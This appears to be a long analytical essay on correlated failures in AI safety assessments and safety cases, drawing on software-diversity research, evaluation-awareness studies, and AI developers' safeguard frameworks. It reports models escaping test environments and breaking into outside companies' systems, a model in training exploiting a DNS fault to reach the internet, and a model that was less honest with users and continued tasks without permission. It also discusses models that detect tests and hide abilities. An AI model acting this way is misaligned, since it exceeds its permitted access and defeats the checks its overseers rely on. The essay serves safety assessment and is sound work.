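Eckhardt and Lee explain the point with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 per cent of the time, rather than the 25 per cent expected if the tosses were independent. The difference arises because both coins are tossed under the same condition, even though neither influences the other.

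For safety assessments, unsafe systems take the place of inputs. Suppose 90 per cent of unsafe systems have obvious flaws, which an assessment misses 5 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent have subtle flaws, which it misses 55 per cent of the time. Overall, it misses the flaw in 10 per cent of unsafe systems. Two separate assessments both miss the flaw with probability 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25 per cent, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25 between their misses. If the first assessment misses a flaw, the flaw is probably subtle, so the chance that the second also misses it rises from 10 to 32.5 per cent.

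The effect can be much larger for very reliable components. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single version fails twice in 10,000 runs. A majority vote among five versions reduces this failure rate by a factor of about 100, while the assumption of independence predicts a factor of more than 100,000. Reaching a failure rate below one in a billion takes seventeen versions, instead of the five that would be enough if they failed independently. These figures depend on a distribution of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee invented because they had hardly any data on real programs.

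They also found that adding versions can make a majority vote worse. If more than half of all programmers would handle an input incorrectly, a vote among more versions is more likely to get it wrong. In one example, the vote fails least often with seven versions and more often as others are added. A rule that requires two passes out of three has the same weakness when most assessors would miss the flaw.

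### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions come from the same pool of programmers and methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If the versions come from two methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function, then

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

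A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, and it is if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. Two versions can then fail together less often than independent ones would.

In the assessment example, suppose A and B each miss 55 per cent of the flaws that are subtle for them and 5 per cent of all others, but no flaw is subtle for both. The chance that both miss a flaw is then 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.55, or 0.75 per cent. This is better than the 1 per cent if their misses were independent, and much better than the 3.25 per cent from using A twice.

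A different method can be worth adding even if it is fairly inaccurate. Suppose B misses 40 per cent of the flaws that are easy for A to detect but only 5 per cent of the hard ones, so it misses 36.5 per cent overall. A and B both miss a flaw only 2.1 per cent of the time, so if the system has to pass both assessments, adding B is better than adding a second copy of A. If passing either one is enough, adding B raises the chance of approving an unsafe system from 10 to 44 per cent.

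In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real project, although one rather contrived experiment had produced a negative correlation. They thought that different methods would usually have somewhat different difficulty functions. If the versions are equally reliable, a pair that fails only when both versions fail is then more reliable on average than Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. But they warn that a different method may be so unreliable that the pair is worse off, and that diversity can even do harm under a two-out-of-three vote.

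Hardware behaves in much the same way. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, attributes joint failures of redundant equipment to operating conditions, such as heat or vibration, that make every component more likely to fail. Components of deliberately different design could also, in theory, fail together less often than components that fail independently.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

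*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another.

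Each program had to pass 200 random cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, so that the entry test would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the cases. But more than one program failed on 1,255 cases, when only about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed together. The test statistic was 100.5, and any value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

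Some of the shared faults came from ordinary gaps in the programmers' knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which was their corrected version of one that earlier researchers had already tried out. The teaching at one university could not explain the pattern either, since all the common faults they had analysed by then involved programs from both universities.

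Redundancy still helped a good deal. On average, a single program failed about seven times in 10,000 cases, and a group of three under majority vote failed about four times in 100,000, so voting made the system roughly 17 times more reliable. Judging by the programs' individual failure rates, if they had failed independently, a group of three would have failed about once in a million cases, an improvement of more than 600-fold. These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

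Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment for years, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise, that the 200 entry cases were far too few, and that the problem was too small for the designs to differ much. A later UCLA study found only one identical pair among the 82 faults its teams removed before acceptance. Avizienis conjectured that a stricter development process would have eliminated most of the faults Knight and Leveson found.

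In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their own programs and that the entry test was only a check before the experiment. They also said the UCLA study did not contradict theirs, because it had counted identical faults and had not tested whether failures were independent. In their own experiment, many of the faults that caused joint failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Two assessors could likewise both fail to recognize that a system is unsafe, for reasons that seem unrelated.

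They answered the criticism about the length of the specification by arguing that the UCLA specification had 64 pages because it told the programmers which algorithms to use, which left them less room to differ. They also cited a later experiment led by NASA, the American space agency, with 20 programs and 921,000 cases. The group that analysed it, which included Kelly, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

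Knight and Leveson's reply is convincing on independence, since the critics had no measurements to set against theirs. The complaint about students and small programs is fair, but it applies to the UCLA studies too, and Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result might not extend to other programs. Applying the result to AI safety extrapolates further, because judging whether a safeguard works is a different task from writing a program. The result is still a reason to ask for evidence of independence before relying on it.

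Evidence that assessments fail independently is hard to get. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. Even a modest target, such as 99 per cent confidence that a failure rate is no worse than one in 1,000, requires about 4,600 trials without a failure by the usual statistical rule. For two safety assessments, a failure would be a case in which both pass an unsafe system, so each trial would need a system known to be unsafe, and no AI developer has thousands of those.

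More testing does not necessarily remove shared faults. In their reply, Knight and Leveson describe a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused programs to fail together. A plausible explanation is that people who write tests tend to overlook the same things as people who write programs.

### Models as a shared source of error

In tests of AI systems, the model can be the common cause. If it recognises that someone is testing it, it could hide a dangerous ability in one test and obey restrictions it would otherwise break in another. The inability argument and the safeguards argument would then both rest on tests the model should have failed, even if neither team made a mistake.

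Models can recognise many tests. In their 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one example of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and a human baseline scored 0.92. Models and people both did better on transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a task than on chats.

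These figures measure how well models can recognise a test. Some models, such as Fable 5.2, raise the possibility of a test unprompted, but others may not, and a model that suspects a test need not act on it. If there is a 2 per cent chance that a model recognises every behavioural test and hides what it would otherwise do, the chance that all of those tests are wrong together is at least 2 per cent. Other evidence, such as a check that the model has no network connection, doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

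Several assessments can also be wrong for the same reason when developers use models as assessors, for example to grade answers or search for weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, also from 2025. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the errors of large, accurate models were highly correlated even when the models had different architectures and came from different companies.

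Using a better model from another company as a second grader may therefore add less independence than it seems to. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, a 2025 paper by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, also reports that models used as judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. A grader is then more likely to pass an answer with a flaw it shares. Both papers are about tests with known answers, and correlations may be higher or lower for judgements about safety.

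The same doubt applies to software written by language models. Shape of Code reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program, now that language models can write them cheaply. If one model writes all the versions, they all come from the same training, so they have more in common than the students in Virginia and California had.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask a related question about alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI system behave as its developers intend. They compare seven techniques with seven conditions in which a technique might fail. Three techniques that are cheap to use today have five of these conditions in common. In the first, a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, in the second from another model's ratings, and in the third from a less capable supervisor. All three might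 fail in these conditions:

- AI abilities advance very far or in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads to misbehaviour in many other areas.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to the last condition. The exception is "Scientist AI", a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. Dung and Mai expect such a system to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it. They see more immediate promise in combining debate between AI systems with direct changes to a model's internal representations, because the two mostly fail under different conditions.

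Their analysis is a useful list of things to check, but it doesn't measure correlation. A shared condition matters little if it rarely occurs, and Dung and Mai assign no probabilities. They call the work exploratory, and it is inconsistent in places. Their table lists iterated amplification, in which a person and several AI systems divide up a task, as safe from deception and collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. They also leave safety evaluations out of the comparison. Two of the shared conditions, feigned good behaviour and answers that are hard to judge, would make many evaluations unreliable too, so a technique and its assessment could fail together.

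### One test supplier and several developers

In September 2026 Google disclosed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three outside companies in May, while the Israeli firm Irregular was testing it. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing* reports that, according to Google, a bug in the test environment gave the agents internet access. Google also said that the model mistook the sites for part of the test and stopped in all three cases.

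Irregular had also been testing models from Anthropic and Meta when those models broke out of their test environments. It called the Google case "the same issue" and said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) reports that Irregular's explanation also covers OpenAI, and that the four developers disclosed their incidents separately, with Google last. In *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Moon (2026) attributes the Google incident to a misconfiguration by the testing partner.

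Irregular, the supplier, says its test environment was a common cause of the loss of containment, and Google also places the fault there. But both companies are describing their own incident, and Irregular has an interest in presenting it as one mistake rather than four. It is harder to tell from their statements whether the configuration was identical at each developer or only similar.

The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach outside systems, but not why they entered them. If models from several developers all tend to treat whatever they can reach as part of the exercise, that tendency is a second common cause, and switching suppliers would not remove it.

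Because these incidents share a fault, someone estimating how often test environments fail should count one faulty setup, not four separate failures. Similarly, four good results from one environment would be weaker evidence than four from different ones. Internet access might also have changed the test results, since a model that can look things up may do better on a task designed for a closed network. If so, the scores at several developers would be wrong in the same direction, and their consistency would reassure a reviewer who compared them. None of these reports claims that this happened or that a developer approved a model because of it.

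Google's incident happened in May, but the company says Irregular did not report it until late July. A developer that relies on one supplier both to run a test and to notice when the test goes wrong has only one chance to catch such a fault early.

### Signs that assessments depend on one another

A reviewer rarely has enough data to calculate a correlation, but can ask of any two assessments what single mistake would make both of them pass. The places to look are much the same from case to case:

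| What the assessments share | Example | What could mislead both |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Tests of ability and of a filter use the same set of harmful requests | A dangerous kind of request is missing from the set |
| Threat model | Both consider only novices | A well-resourced team behaves differently |
| Testers | The same red team or grading model does both | They do not know a particular method of attack |
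| Infrastructure | Both run in the same test environment | A model that cannot use the tools there looks harmless |
| Assumptions | Both assume that the model behaves in tests as in real use | The model recognises the tests |

The fact that two reports come from different firms is weak evidence of independence, because both firms may work from the developer's description of the threat and have the same restricted access to the model. Bloomfield and Rushby note that in traditional critical systems, the people who verify a system need technical and organisational independence from its developers, to a degree that depends on how much is at stake. An outside firm that reruns the developer's tests has only organisational independence, while a second team inside the company that uses a different method has only technical independence.

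Knight and Leveson drew a similar lesson from hardware. Hardware designers look for failures that redundant parts could have in common and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the parts fail differently. A developer could do the same with its assessments. For instance, one team could write the list of harmful requests for the ability test, and another team, working from a different account of the threat, could write the list for the filter.

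If a safeguard is easy to modify, the developer can also measure the dependence between assessments directly by planting flaws in it. Suppose the developer plants 100 flaws, one at a time, and each of two assessments misses ten. If their errors are independent, they should share about one missed flaw. If they share four, the correlation is about 0.33, and independent errors would produce an overlap that large less than 1 per cent of the time. Planted flaws are easier to obtain than real unsafe systems, but somebody has to think of them first, so the true correlation may well be higher for unanticipated flaws.

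## Requiring every claim to hold

Under an any-pass rule, one mistaken pass can decide the outcome, so a decision-maker may instead require every assessment to pass, which makes approval harder to get. A developer can also write an argument that needs every claim to be true, but such an argument has more ways to be wrong. A safety case that combines these two requirements gives less protection than a reader might expect from the word "all".

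### A strict rule and a fragile conclusion

Suppose a conclusion depends on eight independent claims, and a reader is equally confident in each. The chance that all eight are true is that confidence raised to the eighth power:

| Confidence in each claim | Chance that all eight are true |
|---|---|
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% |

To be 90 per cent sure of all eight together, the reader would have to be 98.7 per cent sure of each.

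Claims about the same system are seldom independent. For two claims, the general rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

In a longer chain, the reader has to judge each claim assuming the earlier ones are true. If a developer's monitoring is sound, its containment is more likely to be sound too, because the same engineers may have built both. If eight claims each have a 90 per cent chance of being true, and the reader knows nothing about how they depend on one another, the chance that all are true could be anything from 20 to 90 per cent. So a critic who splits a plan into many small conditions, and multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent, can make almost any plan look hopeless. The product is also only the chance that the argument holds, which can differ from the chance that the system is safe.

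Now suppose that the developer assesses each claim once, and each assessment is right 90 per cent of the time. Under an all-pass rule, an unsafe system gets through only if every assessment of a false claim errs. That takes eight errors if all eight claims are false, but only one if a single claim is false, because the other seven claims are true and should pass.

| False claims among the eight | Chance that all eight assessments pass |
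|---|---|
| none | 43% |
| one | 4.8% |
| two | 0.5% |
| eight | 0.000001% |

The assessment of the false claim would, on its own, let the system through 10 per cent of the time. The all-pass rule reduces this to 4.8 per cent only because the other seven assessments sometimes fail true claims by mistake. Those mistakes also cause the rule to reject 57 per cent of systems whose claims are all true.

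If each claim was 90 per cent likely to be true beforehand, eight passes still raise the chance that all eight are true from 43 to 91 per cent. A second independent pass on every claim would raise it to 99 per cent, but only 19 per cent of fully sound systems would pass all sixteen assessments.

### Dividing up a risk budget

A developer can also start from the total risk it is willing to accept and divide it among the hazards. The union bound makes this possible. If F₁ to F_n are the ways in which the system could cause harm, then

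P(at least one of them happens) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(F_n)

With two hazards, the sum of their probabilities double-counts the cases in which both occur, so it can overstate the probability that at least one occurs but never understate it. This bound holds however the hazards depend on one another, which is useful because developers know little about common causes.

Splitting a total budget of 1 per cent equally among eight hazards gives each 0.125 per cent. If the hazards are independent, the true total is 0.996 per cent, so the bound is almost exact. It is much looser for large risks. Eight hazards at 10 per cent each add up to 80 per cent, but the true figure is 57 per cent if they are independent. The shares don't have to be equal. A developer that can't get one hazard below 0.5 per cent could still meet the budget by holding the other seven to about 0.07 per cent each.

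The smaller each hazard's share of the allowed failure rate, the more trials are needed to show that the hazard stays within it. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure rate is below 1 per cent, a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure. For 0.125 per cent, the tester needs about 2,400. If eight such results each have a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 40 per cent. To have 95 per cent confidence in all eight using the union bound, the tester can allow each result only a 0.625 per cent chance of being wrong, which takes about 4,060 trials per hazard without a failure.

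The bound also covers only the hazards on the list. A developer could reserve 0.2 per cent for hazards that nobody has thought of, leaving 0.1 per cent for each of the eight listed hazards. No test can show that the reserve is large enough, but a reviewer can at least ask the developer to justify the figure.

Some people think the budget for harm to outsiders should be zero. Sean Heelan, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, complains that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks the company should train only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. thezvi would accept some expected damage if it stayed well within OpenAI's means and the company paid for it, but views potentially catastrophic damage very differently. thezvi's position seems more workable, since no real test can show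 that a risk is zero.

### "And" and "or" in a long-term plan

Plans for making future AI safe also depend on many conditions. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). By this they mean a system at least as good as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They make four background assumptions:

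- Nothing fundamental limits AI systems to human-level abilities.
- Powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030.
- Automated research could plausibly set off a runaway acceleration in progress.
- Progress is roughly continuous, with no large jumps in general ability as long as inputs such as computing power grow gradually.

It would be a mistake to multiply the probabilities of these four, because the plan doesn't need all of them to hold. If abilities stopped at human level, or if progress turned out to be slow, the authors would have prepared for a harder problem than the one they faced. The plan does rely on continuity, because the authors expect to find their mistaken assumptions by testing as abilities improve. If AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, they think they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

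The rest of the plan combines requirements that must all be met with requirements where meeting any one is enough. Shah and colleagues describe four areas of risk: misuse by people, misalignment, mistakes by the AI, and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems. Severe harm could come from any of them, so all four have to be under control. The paper addresses misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely, and they think structural risks often call for new norms or institutions. Barrett and colleagues, the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case, are more concerned about mistakes. They write that mundane unreliability, rather than misalignment, could cause severe harm.

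The alternatives appear within each area. For misuse, the developer can show that the model lacks dangerous abilities, in which case the plan calls for no safeguards. Otherwise, the developer has to protect both its own service and the model's weights. For misalignment, the first line of defence is to try to train an aligned model. The second is to use monitoring and access controls to prevent severe harm if that training fails.

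Some invented probabilities show how much the second line of defence adds. Suppose the plan succeeds against misuse with probability 95 per cent, against mistakes with 99 per cent and against structural risks with 90 per cent, and that continuity holds with 95 per cent. Each line of defence against misalignment works 80 per cent of the time, and all of these are independent. The whole argument then holds 64 per cent of the time with one line of defence against misalignment, and 77 per cent with both. Keeping one line and making the defences against misuse perfect would raise the 64 per cent only to 68. Adding an alternative for the weakest claim therefore helps more than further work on a strong one, although a sudden jump in ability might defeat both lines of defence at once.

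Even the 77 per cent is too high an estimate of the plan's success, because Shah and colleagues say their four areas are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. A misaligned system might, for example, recruit a malicious person to help it steal its own weights. Shah and colleagues expect safeguards against misuse and against misalignment to both help in that case, but they leave open whether such combinations of risks need safeguards of their own.

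Pursuing several approaches at once is good practice in research, even for someone who rejects disjunctive arguments in a safety case. If four approaches each have an independent 30 per cent chance of producing a working safeguard, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 per cent. That is a good reason to pursue all four while nobody knows which will succeed, but not to release a model, because there is still a 24 per cent chance that none works. By the time of release, the developer should be able to say which safeguard it relies on, or show that the combination is enough.

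### Turning Google DeepMind's "or" into an "and"

The reviewers advised Google DeepMind to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks both stealth and situational awareness, instead of at least one of them. With H for severe harm, S for stealth and A for awareness, as before, the converted argument is:

1. If H, then (S or A).
2. (not S) and (not A).
3. Therefore, not H.

The premise in line 1 is now only that harm requires at least one of the abilities, which is easier to believe. The claim in line 2 is harder to establish. If both hold, the argument also covers harm by a model with only one of the abilities, which the original argument did not cover.

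Whether the conversion makes the conclusion more credible depends on the evidence. Take the reader from the earlier example, who is 80 per cent sure that the model lacks stealth and 70 per cent sure that it lacks awareness. Suppose this reader gives 60 per cent to the premise that harm requires both abilities, and 85 per cent to the premise that it requires at least one. If all of these judgements are independent, the two arguments compare as follows:

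| | Original argument ("or") | Converted argument ("and") |
|---|---|---|
| Premise about harm | 60% | 85% |
| Claim about the model | 94% | 56% |
| Both | 56% | 48% |

Here the conversion makes the argument slightly weaker. If the reader were 95 per cent sure that each ability was missing, the original argument would reach only 60 per cent and the converted one 77 per cent. So the conversion helps when the evidence about both abilities is strong, but Barrett and colleagues rated it weak for both. To follow their advice, Google DeepMind would need much better tests as well as a different connective.

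The company can also use both arguments, because it tested for both abilities. The original argument covers the 60 per cent chance that harm requires both abilities, and the converted one covers the further 25 per cent chance that it requires only one. The chance that at least one of the two arguments is sound is 0.6 × 0.94 + 0.25 × 0.56, or about 70 per cent, higher than for either alone.

The remaining 15 per cent in the reader's judgement of the premise is the chance that harm requires neither ability. This includes the reviewers' scenarios about employees' mistakes, which no evidence about stealth or awareness can rule out. Barrett and colleagues also describe "precursor pathways", in which a model already in use weakens the developer's defences and a later model exploits the gaps. The earlier model might do this deliberately, or the defences might weaken because staff come to rely on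 it too much. A model that lacks both abilities could still contribute to harm in the second way.

Google DeepMind could add a third claim, that no mistake by an employee will give the model dangerous access. That claim is about the company, so the evidence would have to come from permissions, procedures and how staff follow them, not from testing the model. In one of their counter-cases, the reviewers argue that product tests alone never justify releasing a system that could cause severe harm, and that the developer must also provide assurance about its processes and organisation. They cite aviation, cars, nuclear power and medical devices as industries that already do this. But even with more claims, the argument fails if it misses a pathway, whether it requires every claim to hold or only one.

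### Whether OpenAI requires all three of its safeguards

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before a system with "High" capability is deployed. A system at the higher "Critical" level needs them during development too. As stated, the rule requires a result but leaves open whether one strong safeguard could be enough to achieve it.

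The company became more specific on 18 August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its coming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names "three reinforcing safeguards": monitoring to detect harmful behaviour, alignment to make it less likely, and security measures to limit what a model can reach. Each comes with its own requirements:

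- OpenAI requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. For Astra, it requires monitoring of all use with tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
- It requires the strictest security for work with Astra and for all other work related to cyberattacks.
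- It requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, although it gives no passing score.

According to OpenAI's summary of the Astra launch, the company combined stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does, and an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. In another statement on Astra, OpenAI describes detecting and containing misaligned actions as "a second layer of defense", in addition to a very high standard of alignment. On this account, a developer still needs monitoring and containment even when a model is well aligned.

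OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that the guidelines again rely on alignment training, containment and monitoring. They include thresholds that block further work, records that nobody can alter and a system that pauses a run automatically. They cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer that followed them fully would still need a separate argument for using the model internally or releasing it.

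The guidelines also require several people to approve. thezvi lists the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist, and would add the board and members of the technical staff so that the power to block a run is not confined to one level of management. Requiring more approvals makes the rule stricter, but if everyone relies on the same documents, a mistake in them can mislead everyone. thezvi is also uneasy about the guidelines' reliance on lists of risks, and doubts that following the guidelines in full would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

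The clearest answer on substitution came in November, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it knows less about a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model has broader access. At each stage, it asks whether "the combined protections are sufficient" for the model's abilities and access, and requires a safety review before the next stage.

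OpenAI expects all three safeguards to be present, but a stronger one can partly make up for a weaker one. This is sensible, because nobody can demand proof that a model still in training is aligned. But a company confident in its containment might settle for weak monitoring and call the combination sufficient. Fixed minimum standards for each safeguard would prevent this, and the blocking thresholds in the September guidelines are a step in that direction.

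OpenAI's experience is a reason not to rely too heavily on containment to make up for weaknesses elsewhere in a safety case. In August it said it had designed its network controls so that compromising one workload or service would not by itself give access to the internet. The Chinese outlet ITHome (2026) reports that on 20 September a model in training used a faulty DNS setting to get limited internet access.

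### What strictness costs

Strict requirements delay work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other workloads were waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research". It prioritised moving safety and alignment work, which suggests that the new controls had delayed some of that work too. Monitoring alone adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. According to ITHome, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the incident of 20 September.

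A delay is wasteful only if the system was safe enough to go ahead, and this is hard to establish afterwards. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. According to thezvi, it was less honest with users about what it had done and continued tasks without asking for permission. The rejection looks correct. But if a developer publishes only its reasons for rejecting models, outsiders cannot estimate how many of them were safe enough to release.

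If the rule rejects too many sound systems, the developer will be tempted to loosen the tests. In the example with eight claims, the all-pass rule rejected 57 per cent of fully sound systems. To bring this down to 10 per cent, the developer would have to loosen each assessment until it wrongly failed a true claim only 1.3 per cent of the time. Suppose this raised the chance of mistakenly passing a false claim from 10 to 30 per cent. A system with one false claim would then be accepted 27 per cent of the time instead of 4.8 per cent. The rule would still require every assessment to pass, so someone who looked only at the rule would see no change.

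Competition adds to the temptation. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026), OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose common standards that would require every company to show it has adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of ability. Shah and colleagues also want broader agreement on standards, to prevent a "race to the bottom on safety". Thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

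Common standards would reduce developers' incentive to loosen their own tests, if outsiders can tell when a model has reached the relevant level. OpenAI proposes to determine this partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, and InfoCom reports that third parties cannot verify them.

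## Redundant safeguards and several lines of argument

A developer who cannot make one safeguard reliable enough can add another, and a developer with weak evidence can collect more of a different kind. Both are called redundancy. With a second safeguard, harm occurs only if both fail, whereas a second line of argument changes only how confident people can be about the system's safety.

### Two channels and two legs

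Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had both redundant safeguards and several lines of argument for its safety. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) describe its two protection systems in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, and the secondary is hard-wired and much simpler. Either can shut the reactor down, so the reactor keeps running in a dangerous condition only if both systems fail.

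The engineers also had to justify a failure rate for the primary system's software. They used a multi-legged argument, in which several lines of argument support the same claim. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes such arguments as having one leg about the quality of the design process and another about the finished product.

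Sizewell B could have had either kind of redundancy without the other. If it had had only the primary system, the two-legged argument would have been just as strong, but there would have been no backup against a fault that neither leg revealed. If it had had both systems but only one kind of evidence about each, the second system would still have backed up the first, but there would have been less reason to trust either.

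### How legs combine

Bloomfield and Littlewood treat each leg of an argument as evidence and assumptions that together support a claim with some degree of confidence. For example, the claim might be that a protection system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which it has to act. In a testing leg, the evidence might be 4,603 demands without a failure, which gives 99 per cent confidence in the claim, provided the tests represent real demands. In a proof leg, it might be a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification, which makes the claim certain, provided the specification matches what the engineers meant.

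In their scheme, a decision-maker approves the claim only if both legs pass. The argument is still disjunctive, because once two proof legs have both passed, the claim is true if either leg's assumptions are true.

Let a be the doubt that the evidence leaves even if the assumptions hold, and p the chance that the assumptions are false. If the claim is false whenever the assumptions are, which is a cautious way to treat it, the doubt about a single leg is at most

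a × (1 − p) + p

With a and p both at 1 per cent, the doubt is about 2 per cent, twice what the evidence alone would suggest. More tests of the same kind reduce a but leave p where it was. A second leg with different assumptions can reduce the damage from p. Bloomfield and Littlewood work through examples in which a (for a testing leg) and p are both 10 per cent:

| Argument | Confidence in the claim |
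|---|---|
| One testing leg | 81% |
| Two testing legs whose assumptions are always false together | 81% |
| Two testing legs, 5% chance that both sets of assumptions are false | 85.5% |
| Two testing legs, 1% chance that both sets are false | 89.1% |
| One proof leg | 90% |
| One testing leg and one proof leg, with independent assumptions | 98.1% |

The figures for two testing legs cannot exceed 90 per cent, because the calculation treats two valid legs as no better than one. If we optimistically assume that two valid testing legs make the claim certain, the 89.1 per cent figure rises to 97.2 per cent. The mixed argument still does better, because a proof leaves no statistical doubt when its assumptions hold.

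Independent assumptions are hard to find. Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that someone who learns that the tests did not represent real use may also doubt that the engineers understood the requirements, which casts doubt on the specification too. Pieces of evidence can also depend on each other, since a single failure in testing refutes a proof that the software has no faults. Bloomfield and Littlewood also cite a study of physicists' estimates of constants such as the speed of light. For more than a century, the physicists were too confident in the accuracy of their estimates, although many of them worked separately and checked one another's results.

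### How more support can lower confidence

A system with two channels, either of which can act, is always at least as reliable as the better of the two, but combining arguments carries no such guarantee. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) give an example in which a second line of argument, favourable in itself, leaves a reader less confident than the first did alone.

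Their model has a testing leg and a verification leg, and the claim is again fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands. The testing leg relies on an oracle, the means of deciding whether each output is right. The verification leg relies on a specification. Either could be wrong, and if one is wrong the other probably is too. The model makes two cautious assumptions: a wrong oracle never reports a failure, and any system passes verification against a wrong specification. In their example, the reader's confidence in the claim develops as follows:

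| Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Each result alone increases a reader's confidence, but a reader who has seen the tests and then learns of the verification becomes almost ninety times as doubtful.

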